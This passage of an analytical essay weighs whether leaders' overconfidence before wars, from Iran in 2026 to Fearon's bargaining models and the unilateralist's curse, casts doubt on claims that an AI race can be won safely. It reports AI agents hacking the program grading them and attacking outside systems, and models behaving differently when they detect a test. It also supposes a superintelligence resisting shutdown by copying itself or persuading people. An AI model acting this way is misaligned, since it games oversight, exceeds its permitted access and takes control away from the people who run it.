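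In September negotiators met in New York to discuss a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). In November Iran said it could reopen the strait within two days if Washington accepted its conditions. Iran's demands included the release of frozen assets, an end to oil sanctions and fewer American troops in the region (AFP, *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war*, 2026). On 6 December Iran's foreign minister was still offering to reopen the strait, according to *Araghchi* (2026), a report from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

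By then the conflict had lasted forty weeks, at least eight times as long as Trump had predicted for the strikes. The US Department of Defense put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion as of November. Reopening the strait, which had been open until the war began, had become an American war aim.

People disagree about who gained. James Jeffrey, a former American ambassador to Iraq and Turkey, made the case for the United States in *Iran Didn't Win the War*, published by The Washington Institute on 25 June. He conceded that the United States and Israel had missed many of their objectives, including overthrowing Iran's government and ending the nuclear threat. But he argued that almost three years of regional conflict, starting with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, had left Iran much weaker and America's partners much stronger.

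Jeffrey's conclusion depends partly on the date from which he measures Iran's losses. Israel had badly damaged Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah before 2026, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so those gains did not result from the war that began in February. Jeffrey was also writing two weeks before the ceasefire collapsed.

Jeffrey himself says that much of Washington scorned the June deal. Critics could point to the sanctions relief Iran had won and later to the strait, which gave Iran something valuable to bargain with. This case has limits too, because the terms Iran named in the autumn were demands that Washington hadn't accepted, and a government that wants an enemy blockade lifted is presumably suffering from it.

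Even if Jeffrey is right about the balance of gains, Trump's forecast was wrong. Jeffrey himself wrote that the war had not gone according to plan, and a leader can be too optimistic about a war and still come out ahead.

### The same causes in an AI race

None of this evidence comes from AI, so it bears on an AI race only if whatever misled these leaders would also mislead people who plan to win one. Nothing in Lebow's account of wishful thinking is specific to war. Trump and Anthropic's leaders both have a lot at stake in the race, which gives them strong reasons not to look too hard for bad news.

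Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise offers limited protection, because wishful thinking would keep the company from reaching that conclusion. A promise to stop after a particular test result would be stronger because it would leave less room for interpretation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites the psychologist Norman Dixon, who listed ignoring intelligence reports among the common factors in military failures. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss internal safety warnings before the company's models began hacking outside systems, they made much the same mistake.

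Fear of a rival can also make people more confident. Lebow suggests that leaders who feel compelled to act may exaggerate their ability to do what they think is necessary. Johnson argues that states tend to exaggerate both the threats they face and their own strength, and he expects the United States and China to make both errors. Even people who race only as the lesser evil are susceptible to this bias, because someone who thinks America has no choice but to race will find it hard to keep believing that the race will probably end in disaster.

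War planners often fail to account for how the enemy will respond. Johnson writes that when Russia tried to seize Kyiv in 2022, it underestimated Ukraine's will to resist, the breadth of the sanctions and NATO's support for Ukraine. People who plan to beat China in AI could make a similar mistake. Chinese companies have already found ways around American limits on chip sales. The long lead that Anthropic hopes for depends on Washington closing those loopholes and Chinese companies not finding new ones.

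The AI itself could also disrupt the plan. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack the program grading them were a mild example. A more capable system may find ways around controls that worked on a weaker one. A developer who judges the safety of superintelligence by how well controls work on today's models could therefore be as wrong as a general who assumes the enemy won't adapt.

In Iraq and Iran, the opening went much better than what followed, perhaps because the opening is the easiest part to plan. Officers can count targets and aircraft, but not the people who will take up arms a year later. People planning an AI race can likewise count chips and estimate the lead in months, and much of the case for racing is about these numbers. Less of it is about what the winner would do next. Would the United States order China to shut down its AI projects, and what would it do if China, which has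 nuclear weapons, refused? Who would give the superintelligence its orders, and how could anyone remove them from power? Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins doesn't answer these questions. This criticism applies less to Amodei, who has written at length about the dangers.

The wargame also points to a problem with who chooses to take part. People who think they can control superintelligence are more likely to try to build it than people who think they can't, just as the more confident players were more likely to attack. Companies can also lose their doubters. The Anthropic employee who resigned in protest in September, for example, no longer has a say in what the company builds.

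## The case that the war record proves less than it seems

Sadat in 1973 and Japan's leaders in 1941 seem to have gone to war without expecting an easy victory. Sceptics think that many other wars also began without overconfidence, and that the war record therefore gives less reason to distrust claims that an AI race can be won safely.

### How unbiased leaders can end up at war

Johnson thinks positive illusions explain why countries fight when a bargain would leave them better off. The political scientist James Fearon looked for explanations that don't need illusions. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he imagined two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or fight a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. The war is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more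 than $30.

The same is true of unequal opponents. Suppose country A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two countries c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of whatever they are fighting over. Both countries then prefer peace if A's share is anywhere between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. This range is as wide as the combined cost of the war, so a bargain exists whenever fighting is costly. Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Even a throne can be divided in principle, because two princes could take turns, but nobody seems to have suggested this in 1870, when a quarrel over the Spanish throne led to war between France and Prussia.

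The bargain can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each player is certain of victory, each values the war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argues that this disagreement can arise without the vanity in Johnson's explanation, because each government has secrets. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed with them. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better spies than Russia, and it knew how far its own army had improved.

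Japan couldn't just tell Russia how strong it was. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a war plan detailed enough to convince them would also have helped them defeat Japan. Bluffing also makes honest warnings harder to believe. When Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A house seller who never risks a refusal is probably asking too little. Similarly, a leader who can't tell which warnings are bluffs may sensibly demand enough to run some risk of war.

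Russia in 1904 is an imperfect example of missing information. Fearon cites a historian who found that many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and contempt is one of the illusions Johnson has in mind. Fearon also accepts that a fully rational leader would distrust her own estimate because she knows her opponent has secrets.

War can also break out when both sides agree about their chances, if one of them can't rely on the other's promises. To extend the example, suppose there is $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year. A war this year costs each country $20, and the winner takes both sums. One country is declining. It would win a war this year 70% of the time, so war is worth $120 to it (70% of $200, minus $20). By next year its chance will have fallen to 10%, too low to make fighting worthwhile, and its rival will be able to take everything. The most the rival can give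 it this year is $100, so it attacks. Both countries would prefer a deal in which the declining one received $100 now and $30 next year, but the rival would have no reason to pay the $30 once next year came.

Much of the case for racing to build AI has this form. The United States and China might both prefer to go slowly, but neither can be sure the other would keep its word. Checking would be difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes that supposedly can't be shared are really commitment problems, and some people think a decisive advantage in AI is such a prize. Two countries could agree to share control of a superintelligence, but each would have to trust the other not to seize it.

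*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a race in which a catastrophe would ruin the loser as well as the winner. Letting a rival go first gives no protection against such a catastrophe, so the prospect of even an enormous one may deter neither side. On this account, governments could race while judging the danger accurately. But the argument weakens if the rival would be more careful or would stop when the other side stopped.

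Fearon showed that wars can happen without overconfidence, but not that they usually do. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that even Fearon's conditions don't guarantee a war, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If so, no single war can settle whether wars usually happen without overconfidence. Fearon's theory explains why leaders fight, but not why their forecasts turn out too hopeful. A leader who attacks because waiting would be worse has no need to believe that the war will be short, so the sceptics need another explanation for those forecasts.

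### A gap without a bias

Suppose 300 leaders are each considering a war. Each has a 50% chance of winning but doesn't know it. Their advisers' estimates are too low as often as too high, with 100 leaders hearing 30%, 100 hearing 50% and 100 hearing 70%. A leader attacks only if the estimate is at least 60%.

| Estimated chance of winning | Leaders | Decision | Wars won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | Hold back | None fought |
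| 50% | 100 | Hold back | None fought |
| 70% | 100 | Attack | 50 |

A historian who studied the 100 wars would find that every attacker expected a 70% chance of victory and that only half of them won. The attackers overestimated their chances by 20 percentage points, although the average estimate among all 300 leaders was exactly right. The leaders who heard 30% underestimated theirs by as much, but they stayed at peace, so their error doesn't appear in the record of wars.

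The example is extreme because every leader has the same true chance, which makes the estimates pure noise. Suppose instead that half the leaders have a true chance of 40% and half have 60%, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too low, correct or 20 points too high. With the same rule for attacking, the attackers expect to win 67% of the time on average but win 53%, so the gap shrinks to about 13 points. It would vanish only if the estimates contained no errors or if leaders allowed for them before deciding.

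Leaders sometimes turn down wars. In 1954 President Eisenhower considered air strikes to save a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam but decided against them. A list of wars that leaders started leaves out such decisions, so it can't show how well leaders judge wars in general.

The list also leaves out many easy victories. When one side is obviously stronger, the weaker one may give in without a war, as Austria did when German troops marched in unopposed in 1938. The contests that become wars tend to be closer, so it is less surprising that initiators win only about half of them. A country could likewise gain such a large lead in AI that its rivals accepted its terms without a fight, and the outcomes of past wars would then be a poor guide to its chances.

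Hindsight also makes the record look worse. Friedman points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning and loses may just have been unlucky. Yet people who know how a war ended find it hard to remember how uncertain it once looked. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them an outcome. Based on the same account, they thought that outcome was more likely than other readers did, even when it was false. Hindsight may have inflated Lebow's count of miscalculations in the same way, though it can't easily explain away the warnings that leaders ignored.

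Selection doesn't explain all the evidence of overconfidence. In the wargame about diamonds, every player predicted a rank before anyone had chosen to attack, and the average prediction was still too high. The officials in Friedman's study assigned two opposite statements probabilities that added up to about 110% instead of 100%, whether or not they would have acted on those estimates. So some of the bias is real, but the selection argument still undermines attempts to measure it by counting failed wars.

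### The optimists who choose to race

Even if selection explained the whole gap between what attackers expected and what they achieved, an ally deciding whether to help one of the 100 attackers would have been foolish to rely on the 70% estimate. The attackers won half their wars, and the ally would have faced the same odds whether the error came from vanity or bad luck.

The same goes for a company building superintelligence that puts its chance of keeping control at 70%. Pessimists would have been less likely to start such a project, so the estimate is probably on the high side even if the company's leaders are no vainer than anyone else.

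The cause of overconfidence does affect which claims to distrust. A vain leader will probably be too hopeful about everything, but selection inflates only the estimates that influenced the decision. If a company races because it expects to keep control, that expectation is the one to lower. If it races because it fears a Chinese victory, selection will favour people who overestimate that danger, and they may judge their own chances realistically. Amodei's stated reasons for continuing include the danger of authoritarian states getting there first and the belief that people can build AI safely, so both deserve some scepticism.

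The problem grows with the number of people who can act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can do something that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about whether the action would help. If each follows his own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 because he thought that a few "could do little harm".

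In their model, each member's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. If p is that chance and N is the number of members, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is about 50% for four members and 58% for five, even though no member is biased.

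Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less than her estimate. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, a lone decision-maker should act whenever her estimate of an action's value is above zero. With four decision-makers, each should act only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

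An AI race fits this model badly in some ways. The model assumes that all members want the common good, but a company that wins an AI race may make a fortune, and a country may gain power over its rivals. A company may therefore go ahead because it has more to gain, which makes its decision weaker evidence that it has underestimated the danger. The model also assumes that members' errors are independent, but AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so they are likely to share mistakes. If they do, adding a sixth company raises the risk less than the formula implies, but agreement among the companies is also less reassuring.

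The unilateralist's curse is worst when one member of a group acts against everyone else's judgment. Several American and Chinese companies are already racing, and a member of a large majority need not be unusually optimistic. But the companies that can build the most advanced AI are not a random sample of those that might have tried. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that the action was a bad idea and never developed the means. A fair count would include researchers who refused to work on superintelligence and investors who declined to fund it, so agreement among the remaining companies is weaker evidence than it looks.

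The reasoning also applies to people who can block an action. An agreement to slow down may need every leading country to join, so the government most pessimistic about the agreement could prevent it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to distrust whichever extreme estimate decides the outcome, not a general reason for caution.

People may also already allow for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes scientists who each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A thoughtful scientist realises that her choice matters only if nobody else would publish, and that if the others are all holding back, they probably know something she doesn't. But if everyone reasons like this and stays silent, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and she might as well trust her own judgment. The scientists can escape this loop if each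 one who favours publication publishes only some of the time.

One of the post's examples has 15 scientists, each of whom judges correctly 75% of the time, and assumes that the damage from a harmful paper equals the benefit of a good one. Each scientist who favours publication should then publish with a probability of about 15%. If they all followed their own judgment instead, a harmful paper would come out about 99% of the time. The more careful strategy reduces this to about 43%, by the post's formulas. That is a big improvement but hardly safe, and a majority vote would do much better.

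If AI companies already made this kind of correction, lowering their estimates again would be a mistake. The post cites a study that found firms bid very rationally in federal auctions. But firms that bid often can learn from their losses, whereas nobody has yet tried to control a superintelligence, and a failure might leave nobody to learn from it. Outsiders should assume that a company hasn't fully allowed for its own optimism unless there is some sign that it has.

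*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that acting alone has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. This is a good argument against a general rule of deferring to the majority, but it is less persuasive when an action might kill everyone, because one failure could outweigh all the earlier successes.

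### Forecasters who were too cautious

Some people in government are underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 15 Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts gave numerical probabilities in their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside their division later checked what had happened.

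Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.28 for Friedman's officials. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts became more accurate when a stated 75% was read as 90% and a stated 90% as certainty. With similar changes elsewhere on the scale, the typical gap between the stated chances and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Discounting these forecasts for overconfidence would have made them less accurate.

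The analysts were especially cautious about hard questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers. Their caution on important questions counts against the view that high stakes always lead to wishful thinking. The study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, but counting those as partly right, partly wrong or unknown only raised the Brier score to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found that analysts were underconfident. Easy topics didn't seem to explain the good results.

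Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts careful. They had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and they knew that a mistake on an important question would have serious consequences. They also didn't decide policy, so they had no plan of their own to protect, unlike a president who has promised a short war or an executive who has raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence.

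The closest counterpart to these analysts for an AI company would be a safety team or an outside evaluator. A company could employ careful forecasters and still have an overconfident chief executive, so it matters who produced a reassuring estimate and whether the people in charge changed it. It would also help to know how accurate the forecaster has been. Even governments often lack this information, since *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts.

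### When overconfidence pays

Even if leaders are overconfident, their overconfidence may serve them well. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) tested this with a computer simulation of warring states. Johnson also wrote *Overconfidence and War*.

The simulation starts with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. When considering a war, each state multiplies its strength by its own fixed confidence factor. A state with a factor of 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is, and one with a factor of 0.5 thinks it is half as strong as it is. At the start the typical state judges itself correctly, and every state sees its neighbours' true strength.

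In each round, states collect resources from their provinces. Each state then estimates its chance of beating each neighbour and attacks the easiest target if it puts its chance of winning above 50%. States at war with several neighbours have to divide their forces. The odds of winning depend on actual strength, not imagined strength, and the winner takes a province from the loser. The simulation ends when one state is left or when nobody has fought for 50 rounds.

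In every combination of settings that Johnson and colleagues tried without additional war costs, the typical survivor was overconfident. This is surprising, because under these rules overconfident states' mistakes lead them into extra wars against stronger opponents. Moderate overconfidence worked better than extreme overconfidence.

Bold states fought more often. Many perished, but a few won several wars early on and grew too strong for their neighbours. Johnson and his colleagues compare fighting more often to buying more lottery tickets. Bold states were also more likely to attack a weak neighbour while another state was attacking it, which split its defences.

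The results depended on how good the odds had to be before a state would attack. If states require a 70% chance of winning, an unbiased state passes up wars it would win 60% of the time, while an overconfident state mistakes 60% for 70% and attacks. Overconfidence then makes up for excessive caution. If states will attack with less than a 50% chance, underconfidence does better because it keeps them out of wars they would probably lose.

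Overconfidence also helped less when wars caused greater losses. When Johnson and colleagues made both sides lose resources in every war in their model, the survivors became less overconfident as the losses grew. They don't claim that overconfidence still benefits countries today, since modern wars are costly and conquest has become harder to get away with.

An AI race could be a poor setting for boldness for the same reason. In the simulation, a reckless state can destroy itself while others carry on, and no war ruins everyone at once. Losing control of a superintelligence could kill everyone, which would make taking more gambles a bad strategy.

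The simulation also gives little reason to believe a claim that someone can win the AI race safely. The successful states were still wrong about their own strength, and their success came partly from luck. If competition among AI companies works similarly, the leading companies will often be those that took large risks and were lucky. Their leaders may conclude that they have excellent judgment, even though some equally confident competitors have already failed.

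## How an AI race differs from a war

Wars could be a poor guide to an AI race for several reasons. One is that a company can build superintelligence without attacking anyone, whereas a state in the simulation of warring states could grow only by taking a province from another state. In the table below, "smaller discount" marks a reason to trust confident claims about AI more than similar claims about wars, and "larger discount" marks a reason to trust them less.

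| Feature | War | AI race | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Armies fight over the same ground | Each side works in its own laboratories and data centres | Smaller, unless rivals interfere |
| Opposing army | An enemy tries to wreck the plan | No enemy works in the laboratory, but the AI may resist control | Smaller for being first, larger for keeping control |
| Test of strength | Battles show who is stronger | Tests compare today's models, but nobody can rehearse controlling a superintelligence | Smaller for being first, larger for keeping control |
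| Speed of feedback | Bad news usually arrives in time to change the plan | Fast for today's models, perhaps too late for superintelligence | Larger for keeping control |
| Chance to stop or settle | Enemies can agree a truce at almost any time | Rivals can pause beforehand, but perhaps not afterwards | Unclear |
| Who bears the losses | Mainly the countries at war | Possibly everyone, including the winner | Unclear |
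| Second place | Defeat, and perhaps conquest | Anything from buying the winner's products to domination | Smaller for a modest lead, unchanged for a decisive one |

### No enemy in the laboratory

Many war plans fail because an enemy works to defeat them, as Trump found in Iran. Engineers who train an AI model face hard problems, but nobody changes those problems to thwart them. A Chinese company can't ruin an American model just by training a better one. If leaders misjudge wars mainly because they underestimate the enemy, people who plan to build AI should make fewer mistakes of that kind.

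AI developers can also measure some of their progress. They can train a small model and use its results to predict how a larger one will do, whereas a general can't fight a small version of a war first to see how the full one would go. Developers can also try their rivals' public models, which gives them a fair idea of who is ahead. But Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target, and a rival may keep its best model secret.

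A country can also win an AI race without defeating anyone, and coming second is very different from surrendering in a war. For example, if an American company builds a system that finds new medicines, people in China may be able to buy them, and a Chinese company may have a similar system a few months later.

The objection that nobody has to lose an AI race applies to a modest win. But a decisive advantage might deprive a rival of its nuclear deterrent, and its government would regard that as a defeat even without any fighting. People disagree about whether AI could do this to a nuclear power. The more someone claims that winning would achieve, though, the more the race they describe resembles a war. The objection therefore defends Anthropic's claim, which is only that a long lead would be useful, better than it defends Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

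### Rivals that steal, sabotage or attack

Rivals can interfere with one another's work even without a battlefield, and theft may be the easiest way. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Key information leaked to the Soviet Union from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb. Stricter security would make theft harder, but it might put off talented researchers and would concentrate the work in fewer places, which an enemy could destroy more easily.

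Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to go further than theft. They argue that if one great power tried to build an AI that could overpower the others, the others would spy on the project, then sabotage it, and if necessary attack its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side knows that the other would wreck a bid for dominance, neither has much reason to make one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that this would slow both sides, whereas a racer wants to slow only its rival.

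If this is right, an AI race has an enemy after all. The rival also has more reason to interfere as the leader gets closer to success, a problem that ordinary engineering projects don't have.

Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres are weak evidence about what China would do in peacetime, because Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) described this as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres in any conflict. An Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it might be supporting American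 military and intelligence work.

Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* that the threat works only if rivals can see dangerous progress coming and stop it in time. Mateusz notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and that China would be a much harder target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, fear confrontations worse than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear.

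Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is more useful to ask how to make the threats less dangerous. They may be right that states would be tempted, but states don't always act on such temptations. As Mateusz observes, the United States didn't try to preserve its nuclear lead in the 1950s by attacking the Soviet Union.

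The safe-win claim has trouble whichever side is right about deterrence. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal American research, it can keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. They see only three ways for the United States to escape this problem, none of them promising:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have lost its main reason to race.
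- The United States might hide its progress. This would be hard because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers.
- China might think that it could win. But it would think so only in a close race, in which the United States would have no spare time for safety.

### The AI as an opponent

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that a race to superintelligence carries three profound risks: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and the winner might lose control of what it had built. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of losing and of war, but the weapons they produced did not try to outwit their owners.

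An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Because AI is hard to count, both sides might think they would probably win a war. One side might enter a confrontation without realising that the other had hacked its systems. A government might also attack because it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

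Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could cause similar alarm.

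Loss of control is the risk that matters most for the comparison with war, because the AI would take the enemy's place. Most goals are easier for an AI to achieve with more resources and hard to achieve once it is switched off, so a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could have a reason to resist its makers even if it hated no one. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues compare the people trying to control it to small children trying to control an adult.

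The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one wins. That description is accurate only if the winner is bound to lose control of its AI, which is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues accept that a superintelligence's goals might not conflict with ours, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, whether or not it was superintelligent. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if it is by hypothesis beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, without being improbable.

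The danger also gives rivals a reason to help each other, which enemies in a war seldom have. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think countries could likewise share safety research. They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, in which case an American rush to build it first could prompt China to start racing.

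### What developers know about control

Whether developers can keep control depends partly on whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others, since nobody can train an AI on every situation it will meet. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also raised the model's score, but did not improve its results in separate audits.

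In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His statement has some credibility because Anthropic would benefit from being able to report the opposite.

During the summer of 2026, AI agents from leading developers broke rules meant to restrain them and attacked real computer systems. Good results in safety tests are less reassuring than they used to be, because the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

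A general usually learns that a plan is failing while there is still time to change it. After Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, it withdrew and concentrated on eastern Ukraine. AI developers also learn from failures, and today's models give them far more chances to do so than wars give a president. But a superintelligence that could hide its intentions might give no warning, and people might be unable to reverse the first obvious failure. Rendall and colleagues add that success with weaker systems could make everyone complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

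Developers have plenty of practice, but none at controlling superintelligence, the task that matters most. This is a reason to distrust a confident claim about controlling it more than an equally confident claim about winning a war, since a new war at least resembles earlier ones.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

An AI race could be dangerous even if nobody in it were overconfident. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

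A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it given what the others choose, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ set to 2. The best team can then be up to 2 points more capable than the worst, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 point.

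| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, as one would expect. It is more surprising that knowledge does too.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which is a loss of 5 points. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety.

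Now suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by dropping to just below 0.2. It would do so because it prefers a nearly 20% chance of building a working AI to watching a hated rival succeed. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3. The other team could then win only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

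This result complicates the argument that AI races are easier to predict than wars because progress is measurable. Public tests make it easier to judge who is ahead, so claims about being first deserve less skepticism. But if the tests show that a rival is close behind, they may also push the leader to cut corners, which makes its claim that it can keep control less believable.

But when capability counts for little and enmity is low, teams are safer if they all know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, which might be impossible without some sharing of information. The teams in the model know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and they still reach a 42% chance of disaster in a two-team race. Real developers don't know this, and a team that underestimated the danger could do even worse.

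### A race that neither side wants

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that many advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions count against racing.

If superintelligence would be decisive, rivals have a reason to attack before anyone finishes it. Progress would also have to be extremely fast, or rivals could catch up, and that speed would leave little time to work out how to control the system. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its makers' army. Even if it obeyed orders, the few people giving them could use it to overthrow their own democracy. To win, a country would have to avoid a war, then keep control of the system, and then preserve its freedoms. If it had an 80% chance of managing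 each of these after managing the ones before, its chance of managing all three would be about half.

Both governments would therefore prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with simple numbers. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint because the winner still faces all the dangers described above.

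With these payoffs, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1/9, or about 11%. If that chance is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The trust dilemma is also easier to solve than Fearon's commitment problem, because neither side wants to break its promise as long as it believes the other is keeping it.

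Katzke and Futerman think that monitoring could provide enough trust, because training a superintelligence would require huge data centres that other countries could easily observe. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

The most doubtful assumption is that governments see the dangers clearly. A government that was sure it could win safely might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then race whatever its rival did, and the rival would have no reason to hold back either. Overconfidence could therefore keep both governments in a race they would otherwise prefer to avoid. Katzke and Futerman show that rational governments could cooperate, but the record of overconfidence before wars is a reason to doubt that governments will judge their chances rationally.

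It is hard to say whether an AI race is easier to stop than a war. Stopping a race doesn't require an army to retreat under fire, and Amodei's proposal to slow down shows that some of the racers would like a way out. But the losses in a war mount every week, which pushes leaders towards a truce. AI companies earn money from each new model, and the worst harm might come only at the end. If a superintelligence had escaped control by then, it might be too late to negotiate.

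### When a pause serves a country's own interests

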